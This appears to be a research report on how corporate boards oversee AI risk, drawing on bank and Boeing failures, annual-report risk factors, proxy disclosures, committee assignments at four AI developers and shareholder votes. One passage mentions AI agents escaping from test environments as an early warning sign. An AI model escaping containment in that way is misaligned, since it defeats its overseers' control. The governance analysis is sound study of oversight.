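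FCA and PRA's *The failure of HBOS plc* (2015), the official inquiry by two UK financial regulators, found that the British bank's board had failed to challenge a business model built on continuous growth. The directors were capable, but as a group they lacked experience and knowledge of banking. The Financial Services Authority, the UK's regulator at the time, had identified several of the key risks before 2005 but did not act on them effectively. The FCA and PRA also criticised it for trusting senior managers and control functions too much and testing them too little.

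Paul Moore, a former head of regulatory risk at HBOS, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that he had warned the board the bank was growing too fast, and had lost his job. HBOS disputed his account and cited a review by its auditor, KPMG, which had not supported his allegations. Board records may not settle the dispute. According to Mondaq's *Conflicting explanations around the collapse of HBOS*, a further review found that board and committee minutes were often too thin to show what had happened, and that some were missing.

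The HBOS inquiry blamed managers for having no strategy that could adapt in time when conditions changed, for instance by raising capital or finding other funding. It did not blame them for failing to predict a global financial crisis. The same standard is reasonable for boards facing transformative AI. Directors can ask what the company could change, and how quickly, even if they cannot say when transformative AI will arrive.

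Banks' self-assessments were weak evidence. In early 2009, after governments had rescued much of the industry, 19 of the 20 institutions rated their risk committees as fully in line with recommended practice. All 20 gave themselves the top rating for governance policies and for roles and responsibilities. The supervisors thought the ratings were too positive overall.

The problem persisted after the post-2008 reforms. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and depositors tried to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve's review found that the bank had repeatedly breached its own limits on interest rate risk. In 2022 its managers made the risk appear smaller by changing the assumptions in a model, but left the risk itself largely in place. They did not give the full board adequate information, and the board did not hold them to account.

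### Absent, generic or discounted

| | Companies before Covid-19 | Boeing | Banks before 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the papers contained | Usually nothing, otherwise mostly an item in a list | Plenty on production and sales, little on safety | Regular risk reports that understated extreme losses |
| Main failure | Absent or generic | Absent before the first crash, discounted after it | Discounted, often before reaching the board |
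| Who knew more | Public health experts | Some engineers and pilots | Some risk managers and supervisors |
| What might have helped | A plan for a sudden loss of customers, whatever the cause | A direct route from engineers to directors | Stress tests that covered all assets, and risk managers with more authority |

Companies that only use AI most resemble those in the first column, so they would probably mention an AI catastrophe only in passing. They could still prepare for its effects, such as losing a critical supplier, without agreeing on what would cause it.

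An AI developer with a safety team and a published safety framework is unlikely to omit catastrophic risk from its board papers entirely, as Boeing did with safety. It could more easily repeat the banks' mistake, in which specialists produce careful reports but the worst outcomes are left out or given little weight against revenue. More reports would not fix this. Citigroup's risk committee met twelve times in 2007 and Lehman's met twice, yet both banks ended up in serious trouble.

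### Why the comparison is limited

These board records come from companies that had disasters. Many other companies had equally poor board papers and no disaster, but nobody obtained their minutes. Suppose 80% of manufacturers have no board safety committee, and such committees make no difference. Two manufacturers that suffer disasters would then both lack one 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so finding the same gap at both would prove very little. The count of annual reports avoids part of this problem because it covers thousands of companies, but researchers chose to count mentions of pandemics because one had just occurred.

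Hindsight also makes a warning look clearer than it was. An investigator who knows that MCAS caused a crash can find the important email among 630,000 pages, while a director at the time would have had to pick it out from many other complaints, most of them about things that never went wrong.

All three disasters had precedents. The influenza pandemic that began in 1918 killed tens of millions of people, design faults had caused aircraft crashes before, and banking crises are centuries old. Directors could have looked up how often such things happened and what had helped. Boards have no past AI catastrophe to look up and may do even worse with AI, but these cases don't establish that they will. People can neglect a familiar danger because they are used to it, and AI developers' executives talk about catastrophe far more openly than bankers in 2006 talked about a crash.

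Boeing's directors had 132 days after the first 737 MAX crash in which grounding the aircraft would have prevented the second and saved 157 lives. AI developers have had much milder warnings, such as AI agents escaping from test environments. If the first serious failure is a catastrophe, their boards will have had only those milder incidents to act on.

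## AI in the annual reports of large companies since 2022

Board papers usually become public only after a disaster, but listed US companies publish annual reports, so researchers can see what thousands of them wrote before anything went wrong. Most large US companies now list AI among their risk factors, compared with about one in eight in 2023. They write mainly about damaged reputations, cyberattacks, new rules and faster competitors. Hardly any company that uses AI but doesn't develop it appears to mention a catastrophe, though nobody has counted properly.

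A risk factor alone reveals little about a board, because managers and lawyers usually draft it and a majority of the directors must sign the report that contains it. At most, it shows that the company has recorded the risk, which is the first of the five tests. The Center for Audit Quality's *AI, Digital Assets, and Sustainability* (2025) says that most of what companies write about AI is outside the financial statements, so auditors only "read and consider" it.

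### How many reports mention AI

The most widely quoted figures come from the Conference Board, a research group whose members are mostly large companies. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* found that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a material risk in 2023 and 72% did so in reports available by 15 August 2025. Fortune (2025) gives 58% for 2024. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (April 2026) put the share at 83%. That figure uses data up to December 2025, so it is probably a fuller count for 2025.

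The Conference Board looks only at the Risk Factors section of annual reports (Morrison 2025, *S&P 500 AI-Related Risk Factor Disclosure*). Its definition of AI includes robotics and automation, so a manufacturer's warning about its robots could count.

Other researchers' figures for roughly the same period range from 43% to 90%, mainly because they counted different things. The loosest test is whether a report mentions AI anywhere. Two Brattle Group consultants, writing for Bloomberg Government, searched for ten terms, including "machine learning", "neural network" and "ChatGPT". The AI software firm Metal ran a similar analysis of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, which CIO Dive reported. *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026), from the investment publisher The Motley Fool, gives a count for the 2026 filing season.

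A stricter test is whether a company mentions AI as a risk. *The number of Fortune 500 companies flagging AI risks has soared 473.5%* (Ma, 2024) reports that Arize AI, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, applied this test to the Fortune 500 in 2024. The largest study of this kind is *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025), from Maastricht University, which searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 US companies. The researchers checked 385 keyword matches by hand and found only two that were not about AI.

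*Their capital at risk* (Greaves, 2025), a study by the UK research group the Autonomy Institute, measured whether companies had changed their warnings about AI. It compared the two latest annual reports of every S&P 500 company as of May 2025. Software matched the sentences in the two reports and picked out the words that differed. The study then used a language model to identify changes that concerned AI and added something meaningful. A company would count if it added a meaningful sentence to an old AI warning, but not if it repeated the warning word for word.

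| Source | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Government | S&P 500 | Any of ten AI terms | 55 companies in 2019, 444 in 2024 |
| Center for Audit Quality | S&P 500 | Any mention of AI | 359 companies in 2023, 448 in 2024 |
| Metal, in CIO Dive | Fortune 500 | Any mention of AI | 29% in 2022, later 85% |
| The Motley Fool | S&P 500 and Nasdaq-100 | Any mention of AI | 437 of 515 companies in reports filed in 2026 |
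| Arize AI, in Ma | Fortune 500 | AI as a risk | 49 companies, then 281 a year later |
| The Conference Board | S&P 500 | AI as a material risk | 12% in 2023, 83% in 2025 |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | All US filers | AI terms in the risk factors | 4% for 2020, 43% for 2024 |
| Greaves | S&P 500 | A new or expanded AI risk | 380 companies in a year |

Counts that use similar tests agree fairly well. Arize AI's figures work out to 10% and 56%, close to the Conference Board's 12% and 58%. The Maastricht figure is lower mostly because its sample includes thousands of small companies. The Maastricht count dates reports by the period they cover, and companies usually publish their 2024 reports in early 2025, so its 43% for 2024 should be compared with the Conference Board's 72% for 2025.

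The share of large companies that mention AI in their annual reports is already so high that it can't rise much further. The Motley Fool's 85% is a little below the 90% that the Center for Audit Quality found in the previous year's reports. Companies probably haven't stopped writing about AI, since the Motley Fool's data end in mid-October, before companies such as Apple normally file. The warnings about AI are short. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found an average of 2.7 different sentences on AI risk per company in reports for 2024, while the risk sections of Fortune 500 companies run to about 13 pages.

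### The UK and Europe

Mentions of AI as a risk rose similarly among British companies. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used a language model to classify passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4.8% in 2022 to 9.8% in 2023, 30.4% in 2024 and 41.2% in 2025. Among the 339 reports collected for 2026 by April, it was 66.4%. Jaworski and Sutton also compared the model's labels with a human reader's on 474 passages. The human reader disagreed with 18% of the model's AI risk labels, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower.

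Company size and regulation both seem to affect whether annual reports mention AI as a risk. In 2025, 68.6% of reports from FTSE 100 companies did, which is close to the US figure for large companies. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, only 6.4% did. AIM companies do not have to follow the UK Corporate Governance Code, which calls for an assessment of emerging risks, and they also have smaller legal departments.

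For the rest of Europe, The Conference Board's *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) found a clear increase after 2023 among companies in the S&P Europe 350. Financial, industrial, communications and technology companies accounted for most of the increase.

### What the warnings are about

| Type of AI risk | S&P 500 companies that disclosed it in 2025 (The Conference Board) | S&P 500 companies that added or expanded it (Greaves) | UK reports that mentioned it in 2025 (Jaworski and Sutton) |
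|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation | 38% | No figure | 16% |
| Cybersecurity | 20% | 39% | 26% |
| Competition | No figure | 34% | 27% |
| Regulation | 8%, for changing rules alone | No figure | 21% |

These categories are much less reliable than the totals. Greaves found that 39% of S&P 500 companies had written something new about attackers using AI, nearly double the share that the Conference Board says disclosed any AI cybersecurity risk. The two must have defined the category differently. The top category also varies by source. The Conference Board ranks reputation first, Metal ranks cybersecurity first, and the Maastricht researchers rank legal risk first. Jaworski and Sutton's model and their human reader often chose different categories for the same passage, with an average overlap of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement.

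Companies worried about their reputations mostly feared AI projects that failed to deliver and mistakes in front of customers. According to Greaves, the number of S&P 500 companies that mentioned AI bias rose from 70 to 146 in a year, and the number that cited the EU's AI Act rose from 21 to 67. Another 57 companies added or expanded warnings that they might not recoup their spending on AI.

Utilities are unusual in writing about AI as a large customer. Ten of the 31 in the S&P 500 added passages about how much electricity AI will need, and several warned that the demand might never arrive. In the UK, 112 of 140 reports from energy companies in 2025 did not mention AI as a risk, so the electricity company in the earlier example could leave its scheduling agent out of its annual report without standing out.

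### Catastrophe and transformation

No study appears to have counted how many annual reports mention an AI catastrophe. The nearest attempt is the second half of the Maastricht study, in which two researchers read the sentences about AI in the risk factors of 50 companies. These were the ten largest US technology companies, 20 companies chosen at random, and 20 chosen at random from those that first mentioned AI as a risk in their 2024 reports but did not describe it as part of their business.

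The researchers sorted 444 sentences using a standard list of AI risks that includes dangerous capabilities and AI pursuing goals that conflict with human values. They found no disclosure of dangerous capabilities, and their results list no company as disclosing the risk of conflicting goals.

The category "cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm" contains 27 of the 50 companies, but this does not show that half of them warned investors about mass harm. The examples given are much more ordinary. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that AI was helping to make cyberattacks larger and more frequent.

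The sample is too small to show that such warnings don't exist. Leaving out the ten technology giants, suppose that 7% of companies that mention AI risk had written about dangerous capabilities. A random sample of 40 would still contain none of them about one time in eighteen:

0.93⁴⁰ ≈ 0.055.

So the true share could be several per cent, which across all US filers would be more than a hundred companies.

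Jaworski and Sutton sorted UK risks into ten categories, none of which covers catastrophe. To check whether they had missed anything, they asked a model to label 100 risk passages in its own words. It labelled 96 of them, and every theme fitted one of the existing ten. Catastrophe was evidently not a common theme, though a sample this small could easily have missed a rare one.

The closest measure for transformative AI is The Motley Fool's search for "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" and similar terms. Of the 515 large companies, only Meta, an AI developer, used one of these terms in an annual report filed in 2026. Across all types of SEC filing, including quarterly reports and press releases, 29 companies of any size had used the terms since January 2023, 21 of them for the first time after June 2025. Fourteen described the technology as an opportunity and six as a risk.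 By comparison, about a fifth of US annual reports used a pandemic-related term in 2018, before Covid-19.

These terms are a poor proxy, because a company can describe economic upheaval without using any of them. Essex Property Trust, which rents out homes in California and Seattle, warned in 2025 that demand for housing could fall if employers used "artificial intelligence to replace workers". Accenture wrote that AI could take over some of its services and leave its consultants with less work. Greaves found only six S&P 500 companies that listed job losses from AI as a risk. These companies come closest to telling investors about an economy transformed by AI, and they describe it through its effects on rents, fees and staff morale.

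Tech Policy Press' *AI Isn't a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure* argues that a runaway superintelligence doesn't belong in corporate filings, and that investors need to know about risks that come from competition between companies. The disclosure rules already imply roughly this for a retailer. But some commercial risks could also be very large, such as many companies depending on the same AI supplier. Jaworski and Sutton found that 98 UK company reports from 2025 named Microsoft as an AI supplier, more than twice as many as named Google, the second most common. Only 19% of the reports named or referred to an outside AI supplier, so investors can hardly judge how exposed a company is.

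### Generic and specific wording

Before 2022, most companies' annual reports did not warn about AI. Only 55 S&P 500 companies used any of Bloomberg Government's terms in their reports for 2019, and they used about one term each on average. According to Greaves, Adobe and the insurance broker Marsh McLennan were the first S&P 500 companies to mention deepfakes, in 2019. The retailers Kohl's and AutoZone first mentioned AI among their risks in their reports for 2024.

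The later warnings vary considerably in how much they reveal. Fiserv, a payments company, included one that could apply to almost any company, writing that there was "no assurance that our use of artificial intelligence will enhance our products or services".

The hospital operator HCA Healthcare warned more specifically that a supplier's security failure or breach of contract could mean that "our confidential information becomes part of a model" available to other users. The online marketplace eBay reported that someone had used AI to imitate the voice of one of its senior leaders in an unsuccessful attack.

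Jaworski and Sutton tried to measure these differences. They called a passage boilerplate if it could appear unchanged in any report, moderate if it identified a specific area of risk, and substantive if it explained how the harm would happen and gave concrete controls or targets. Their example of a substantive passage describes a company allocating £5 million to make three AI systems comply with the EU's AI Act by a set date. On this scale, Fiserv's sentence is boilerplate and HCA's is probably moderate.

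Of the 2025 reports that mentioned AI as a risk, about 11% gave mostly boilerplate warnings, 79% gave moderate ones and 10% gave substantive ones. Boilerplate is therefore less common than critics of these warnings tend to assume, but few companies explain what they are doing about the risk. The share of all UK reports that mentioned AI as a risk rose by 36.4 percentage points between 2022 and 2025, while the share with substantive warnings rose by only 3.4 points, from 0.9% to 4.3%.

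### Awareness or copying

The rise could mean that companies have noticed real dangers, or that lawyers have copied wording from other companies' reports to protect their clients from lawsuits.

There is good evidence that companies copy the wording of AI warnings. Meta's report for 2024 warned of "significant risks involved in developing and deploying AI" and said there was no assurance that AI would benefit the business, including its profitability. The data company Palantir published almost the same sentence in its report for the same year, and Fiserv's warning resembles the second half of it. Metal found more than 20 cases of "no assurance" wording about AI in Fortune 500 reports. Such warnings help companies defend against shareholder lawsuits. Metal's author, Pablo Rios, told CIO Dive that a company could face such a lawsuit if it promised 20% savings and missed them.

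The Maastricht researchers found that 26% of companies mention AI in their risk factors but not in their business descriptions. The researchers suggest that companies see risks in AI even when it isn't central to what they do. Cautious lawyers would produce the same pattern, so the figure doesn't help much to distinguish the two explanations.

Differences between industries are some evidence that companies mention AI because they are aware of the risk. In Arize AI's 2024 count, 92% of media and entertainment companies cited AI as a risk, compared with 19% of automotive companies. This is roughly what one would expect if companies were responding to their own exposure, since generative AI could already produce text and images, which compete more directly with media products than with cars. But lawyers copy mostly from other companies in the same industry, which would also make the differences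 larger.

Small changes in wording are more informative. In its report for 2023, the chip maker Intel warned that attackers "may leverage" AI to develop hacking tools, and a year later it wrote that they "are leveraging" it. Salesforce and Visa made similar changes. Here too lawyers had a reason to act. A US appeals court ruled in 2023 that shareholders could sue Facebook for describing the misuse of user data as only a possibility when it had already happened. Fear of similar lawsuits probably made these warnings more accurate.

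Jaworski and Sutton list several other possible reasons for vague wording. Annual reports may encourage hedged language, boards may lack the processes to produce anything more specific, and companies may want to show regulators and investors that they are aware of AI. The Pomerantz Monitor suggests that companies expect closer questions from investors. Stanford Law School's post *Material by Design* claims that companies that stick to boilerplate will face rising costs, but gives no supporting figures.

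Awareness of AI probably started the rise in warnings, and copying then caused much of it. Lawyers had the same reasons to add warnings in 2021, when very few companies mentioned AI as a risk, so something must have drawn their attention, most likely ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the share of UK warnings that are substantive has stayed at about a tenth since 2023, and it should have grown if companies had steadily learned more about their own exposure.

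Companies copy risk warnings from one another, which also makes their annual reports less likely to mention an AI catastrophe. A lawyer looking for wording will find hundreds of examples about cyberattacks and almost none about mass death or loss of control. The first retailer or bank to include such a warning would look unusually exposed, even if it faced no more danger than its competitors. A board could therefore have discussed an AI catastrophe at length without the annual report mentioning it.

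### Whether risk factors predict anything

Research on other risks suggests that these warnings carry some information. In *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), Campbell, Chen and colleagues found that companies facing greater risks disclosed more risk factors, and that investors took the disclosures into account. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen found that companies that changed the wording of their reports the most later had lower share returns than those that changed it the least. Changes to the risk factors were especially informative about later returns.

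That result may not apply to AI. An unusual change can single out a company in trouble, but 76% of the S&P 500 added to their AI warnings in the same year, so an investor would have to look at what each company added.

Cybersecurity provides a more direct test of whether companies' risk warnings predict harm. In *Cybersecurity Risk*, Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023) compared companies' cyber warnings with those that hacked companies published before they were attacked. Companies with similar warnings were more likely to suffer an attack later. The method requires past victims for comparison, so researchers could perhaps use it for AI outages or lawsuits, but not for an AI catastrophe.

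Nobody seems to have tested whether AI risk factors predict losses from AI, and annual reports would be a poor source of data on those losses. After checking by hand, Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of their 9,821 reports described an incident that AI had caused. They think this reflects where companies report incidents more than how often incidents happen.

In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (2025), Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, drawing on its 2023 rule for cyber incidents. Their examples include systematic model failures, major outages and the loss of an essential outside model. Reports of such incidents would let researchers compare companies' warnings with what happened afterwards. However, the examples cover harm to the company and its customers more than harm to society. Companies wrote more about cybersecurity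 after the SEC issued guidance on it, but researchers disagree about whether the disclosures became more useful.

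## Proxy statements and shareholder votes on AI oversight

Annual reports list risks but rarely identify which directors oversee them. Companies give that information in the proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. About half of the largest US companies now tell shareholders that the board or one of its committees oversees AI, but very few explain what information those directors receive. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon train advanced models, yet they do not mention catastrophe when describing which directors oversee AI.

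### How many boards claim the task

Published estimates of the share of companies that disclose board oversight of AI range from 8% to 87%. The lowest comes from *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) by ISS, a proxy adviser, or firm that advises investors on how to vote. ISS reviewed 3,048 US companies in January 2026 and found that 245 disclosed such oversight. Its main competitor, Glass Lewis, read the 2025 proxy statements of the S&P 100, the largest companies in the S&P 500, and found that 54% disclosed it (Wenger, 2026, *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*).

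EY's *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (2025) looked for a named committee at 80 of the Fortune 100. *Corporate AI Governance* (2026), by the Montreal research consortium IVADO, reports the highest figure, for the TSX 60, an index of large companies on the Toronto exchange. ISS-Corporate's *Roughly 15 Percent of Large U.S. Companies Disclose Board Oversight of AI* (2024) provides an early baseline, using proxy statements from September 2022 to September 2023.

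| Source | Companies | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS-Corporate | S&P 500 | Some board oversight of AI | About 15% in 2022–23 |
| ISS | 3,048 US companies of all sizes | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% in January 2026 |
| Wenger | S&P 100 | Oversight by the full board or a committee | 54% in 2025 |
| EY | 80 of the Fortune 100 | At least one committee has the task | 11% in 2024, 40% in 2025 |
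| IVADO | TSX 60 | Direct board oversight | 58% in 2025, 87% in 2026 |

Company size explains most of the spread. If ISS counted the same 54 companies as Glass Lewis, the rate among the other 2,948 in its sample would be about 6.5%. ISS does not explain what it accepted as oversight, so a stricter test may also account for some of the difference. The two studies of very large US companies agree fairly well. Of the companies that Glass Lewis judged to have disclosed oversight, 63% named a committee. Those companies make up 34% of the S&P 100, which is not far from EY's 40%.

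These figures could all understate how many boards oversee AI, because Item 407(h) does not require a company to list the risks its directors discuss. But a board can assign oversight of AI with one resolution, so the Canadian rise of 29 points in a year could be real even if directors' work changed little. IVADO found that few of the companies gave details of what they were doing about AI risks.

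Most boards have assigned AI to an existing committee, usually the audit committee. EY's *Seven questions boards should ask after the 2026 proxy season* (2026) found that 17% of S&P 500 boards had a technology committee, up from 15% in 2022. Smith and Nashed (2025), in EY's earlier *2025 Proxy Season Review*, gave 13% for 2025, so EY seems to have changed how it counts these committees. They also found that the number of S&P 500 companies giving a committee responsibility for AI had more than tripled in a year.

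### What the disclosure leaves out

A proxy statement can prove that some directors are responsible for overseeing AI. For escalation, the fourth test of registering a risk, it shows that someone is there to receive a warning, but not that a warning ever reached them. The electricity company in the earlier example could truthfully write that its audit committee oversees AI while the engineer's report sat in a closed ticket.

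EY's comparison with cybersecurity gives a good idea of how much is missing. It read the same 80 companies' filings for both subjects.

| What the company disclosed in 2025 | AI | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| A committee has the task | 40% | 96% |
| Which manager briefs the directors | 8% | 89% |
| How often managers report | 9% | 99% |
| A director has expertise, or the board wants it | 44% | 86% |

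Part of the difference comes from regulation. Since late 2023, the SEC has required companies to describe how their boards learn about cyber threats. But the share that disclosed how often managers report rose from 44% in 2019 to 77% in 2023, before the rule took effect. AI disclosure could therefore follow the same path without a rule. Even for cybersecurity, only 60% gave an interval, such as quarterly, while the others used words like "regularly".

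Neither column covers what managers told the committee or what it did in response. About 31% of the companies mentioned AI when they explained executive pay, more than three times the share that disclosed how often directors hear about AI. If those pay plans reward managers for adopting AI quickly, shareholders are learning more about managers' incentives to take AI risks than about how directors oversee those risks.

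A more detailed description of AI oversight does not necessarily show whether a board considers extreme outcomes. Wenger calls the disclosure by the arms maker Lockheed Martin exceptional. Lockheed's full board has primary responsibility for AI, its audit committee discusses AI in accounting, another committee assesses AI in classified programmes, and a third oversees a goal to train AI developers in ethical principles. Investors can see who is responsible for what, but cannot tell whether any director has asked what the worst failure of a military AI system would look like.

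### Directors with AI experience

EY found that the share of S&P 500 companies crediting at least one director with AI experience rose from 11% in 2022 to 37% in 2026. The share of all directors with AI experience rose from 1% to 5%. The Conference Board reports a lower share of directors, 2.7% in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021.

With 10.7 directors on an average board, the S&P 500 has about 5,350 board seats, so the two percentages equal roughly 270 and 145 directors. Both organisations use data from the same firm, ESGAUGE, so the database probably isn't the cause of the gap. Timing explains a good part of the gap. The Conference Board's *At Big Companies, Board Diversity Disclosure Falls by Over 30%*, which is probably the source of the 2.7%, only covers filings up to 10 October 2025, so it excludes the 2026 proxy season. Among the Fortune 100, the share of companies with AI in at least one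 director's biography grew by half in a year, from 23% to 35%. The same growth would raise 2.7% to about 4.1%.

The rest may come from definitions, since EY counts AI "experience" and the Conference Board counts "expertise", which sounds harder to claim.

New appointments can explain only part of the increase. S&P 500 boards add about 350 independent directors a year, and 125 more AI specialists would fill more than a third of those seats. In the Fortune 100, EY found that most companies that added AI to a director's biography did so for someone already on the board. Some of those directors will have learned a lot about AI in the meantime, but others probably have the same expertise, described differently. EY's examples of AI experience range from developing AI software to earning a certificate in AI ethics.

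Smaller companies have fewer directors with AI skills. ISS found at least one at 481 of the 3,048 companies it examined (16%), and warned that many of these boards rely on a single expert. Only 275 companies acknowledged having a policy on AI, fewer than had a director with AI skills. ISS was particularly concerned about energy, utilities and materials, where companies are connecting AI to physical infrastructure.

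In 2026, only 6% of TSX 60 directors met the AI literacy standard set by IVADO, a Canadian research consortium, according to *AI oversight is growing faster than board expertise in Canada* (Kervin, 2026). Separately, the law firm Fasken (2026) found that 20% of the Canadian companies it surveyed had directors with specific AI knowledge.

None of these counts distinguishes a director who has run a chatbot project from one who could judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities works. A retailer may need only the first kind of experience, but an AI developer needs directors who can judge such tests, and its proxy statement will rarely show whether it has any.

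### Which committee holds AI at four developers

Alphabet, Google's parent company, has made its board's oversight of AI harder to follow. Alphabet (2024) told shareholders that regular reports from its Audit and Compliance Committee kept the board deeply involved in overseeing AI. In October 2025, the board split that committee's work between an Audit Committee and a new Risk and Compliance Committee.

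Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) includes a table of the risks each committee oversees, which does not mention AI. The Risk and Compliance Committee oversees "principal legal, policy, reputational, and operational risks", while the full board retains oversight of strategy and product innovation. An AI catastrophe could fit under several of these headings, so no single committee is clearly responsible for it. The Risk and Compliance Committee was new and existed for under three months of 2025. It met once that year, while the Audit Committee met thirteen times. The same three directors make up both committees, so the split added no one to do the work.

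Alphabet's chair, John Hennessy, wrote in the same document that the board is "actively engaged" in overseeing responsible AI development. He gave this as a general assurance, without describing what the directors decided. It may well be true, and the board includes Google's two founders and a Nobel laureate in chemistry.

The other three companies divide the work differently. Meta's 2025 proxy statement, as Wenger quotes it, gave its Privacy and Product Compliance Committee responsibility for "artificial intelligence development and implementation, and related risk exposures". This is the clearest assignment of the four, and it is broad enough to include the risk of a catastrophe. Microsoft assigned responsible AI to its Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee. Amazon's board has argued that the full board and its existing committees already cover AI.

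All four companies address catastrophic risk in separate safety frameworks, published by early 2025. These cover severe harms, including help with biological or chemical weapons and large cyberattacks. Under these frameworks, executives and staff make the decisions.

| Company | Who oversees AI on the board | Who decides under the 2025 safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | The full board, with some risks at two committees | Internal safety and compliance councils at Google and Google DeepMind |
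| Microsoft | Environmental, Social and Public Policy Committee | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Meta | Privacy and Product Compliance Committee | A leadership team that reviews the model's remaining risks |
| Amazon | The full board and existing committees | Senior executives, who make a "go/no-go" decision |

At each company, the directors' written duties cover AI but do not mention catastrophe. Responsibility for catastrophic risk belongs to people who are not directors. Somebody may brief the board before a dangerous model is released, but the frameworks do not require the board's approval. A board that has to ask for a say will usually get one, but it may not know there is anything to ask about.

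Directors may become more involved in these decisions through SB 53's quarterly reports of staff warnings and, at Google and Meta, through the independent committee that the White House Accord calls for.

### What shareholders have asked for

Shareholders who want more than the proxy statement offers can put a proposal to a vote at the annual meeting. These votes are normally advisory. Since late 2023, investors have put proposals to a vote at all four companies, mostly to ask for reports on AI.

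| Meeting | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on misinformation from AI | About 21% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Create a board committee on AI | About 10% |
| Meta, May 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 17% |
| Alphabet, June 2024 | Report on misinformation from generative AI | About 18% |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where it gets data to train AI | About 36% |
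| Alphabet, June 2025 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on oversight of AI data use | 12.2% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Write AI oversight into the Audit Committee's charter | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | 1.5% |

Investors used these proposals to ask about lawsuits, privacy, copyright, elections and water, which also dominate annual reports. None of the proposals concerned mass death or loss of human control. Meta's shareholders voted in 2025 on proposals about AI data use and the use of deepfakes in child sexual exploitation. In Canada, Fasken counted 14 AI proposals at the 100 largest companies on the Toronto Stock Exchange.

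The proposal on the charter of Alphabet's Audit Committee is the most relevant to board oversight. The Pension Plan of the United Church of Canada filed it through SHARE, a Canadian group that represents investors. PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, on a site that investors use to coordinate, gives the text. Under the proposal, the committee would formally oversee the responsible development of AI and the risks to users' human rights. It would also raise significant matters with the full board and review whether Alphabet was following its own AI policies.

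SHARE (2026) argued that a formal mandate would make somebody accountable and lead to "timely escalation when risks arise". It cited a $68 million settlement over claims that Google Assistant had recorded private conversations, and criticized the October 2025 changes for removing civil and human rights from the old committee's duties.

Alphabet's board opposed the proposal. It said the full board was already responsible for AI, including its human rights risks, and that existing committees covered legal, operational and reputational risks and reported to the board. It also said directors had "unparalleled technical and scientific depth" and so did not need a prescriptive rule.

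The last reason is the weakest, because expertise does not ensure that a warning reaches the expert. The board could have argued more persuasively that the main job of Alphabet's Audit Committee, under its charter, is to oversee financial reporting, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe could easily become the last item on its agenda, after the quarterly accounts. The Risk and Compliance Committee would have been a more natural place for the duty. A written duty would still have been worth having in either charter because, as the Boeing case showed, judges read charters closely. That is also a reason for a company's lawyers to prefer a general charter.

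ICCR (2026), a coalition of mostly faith-based investors, noted that Alphabet clarified who oversees AI development for the first time since the restructuring when it replied to the proposal. A proposal can therefore lead a company to disclose information even if it loses by a wide margin. This proposal cannot have prompted Alphabet to create its risk committee in October 2025, because the proposal's own text discusses that month's changes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by a vendor of SEC filing data, suggests otherwise, citing the committee as evidence that the proposal influenced the company before the vote.

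Boards at the other companies gave similar answers, saying that existing committees, policies and published reports already covered the subject. This is often a fair reply to a request for another report, but it is less convincing when shareholders ask the board to name a committee, because doing so takes almost no effort.

### Votes that outside shareholders cannot win

Alphabet has two classes of voting shares. Class A shares carry one vote each and trade on the stock market. Class B shares carry ten votes each, and insiders hold nearly all of them. In 2026 Class B made up 6.9% of Alphabet's shares but carried 58.9% of the votes. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together controlled 52.7% of the votes.

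Alphabet does not publish results by class, but the effect is easy to estimate. Shareholders cast 12.37 billion votes on the charter proposal, of which 461 million were in favour. If all 8.36 billion Class B votes were against, then support among everyone else was

0.461 ÷ (12.37 − 8.36) ≈ 11.5%.

The same calculation raises 12.2% support for the data proposal to an estimated 37.6% among outside shareholders, and 9.3% for the misinformation proposal to 28.6%. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* calls the method conservative, but for shareholder proposals it gives the highest possible figure for outside support. The actual figure was lower if any Class B holders did not vote or voted in favour.

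The 37.6% figure is still plausible because a similar proposal on AI data got about 36% at Microsoft, which has one class of shares. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, filed Alphabet's version, which asked about the risks of using data improperly and how the company reduces them, according to PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*. Two other conservative proposals on the same ballot got about 0.2% each, so investors were evidently responding to the subject rather than the filer.

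According to Smith and Nashed, most boards take notice of a proposal once it wins 30% of the vote. With Class B shares voted against it, an Alphabet proposal could have won at most 32%, and would have needed more than 92% of the other votes to reach 30%. Meta has a similar share structure, which Wenger found had masked high support among unaffiliated shareholders for several of the company's 2025 proposals.

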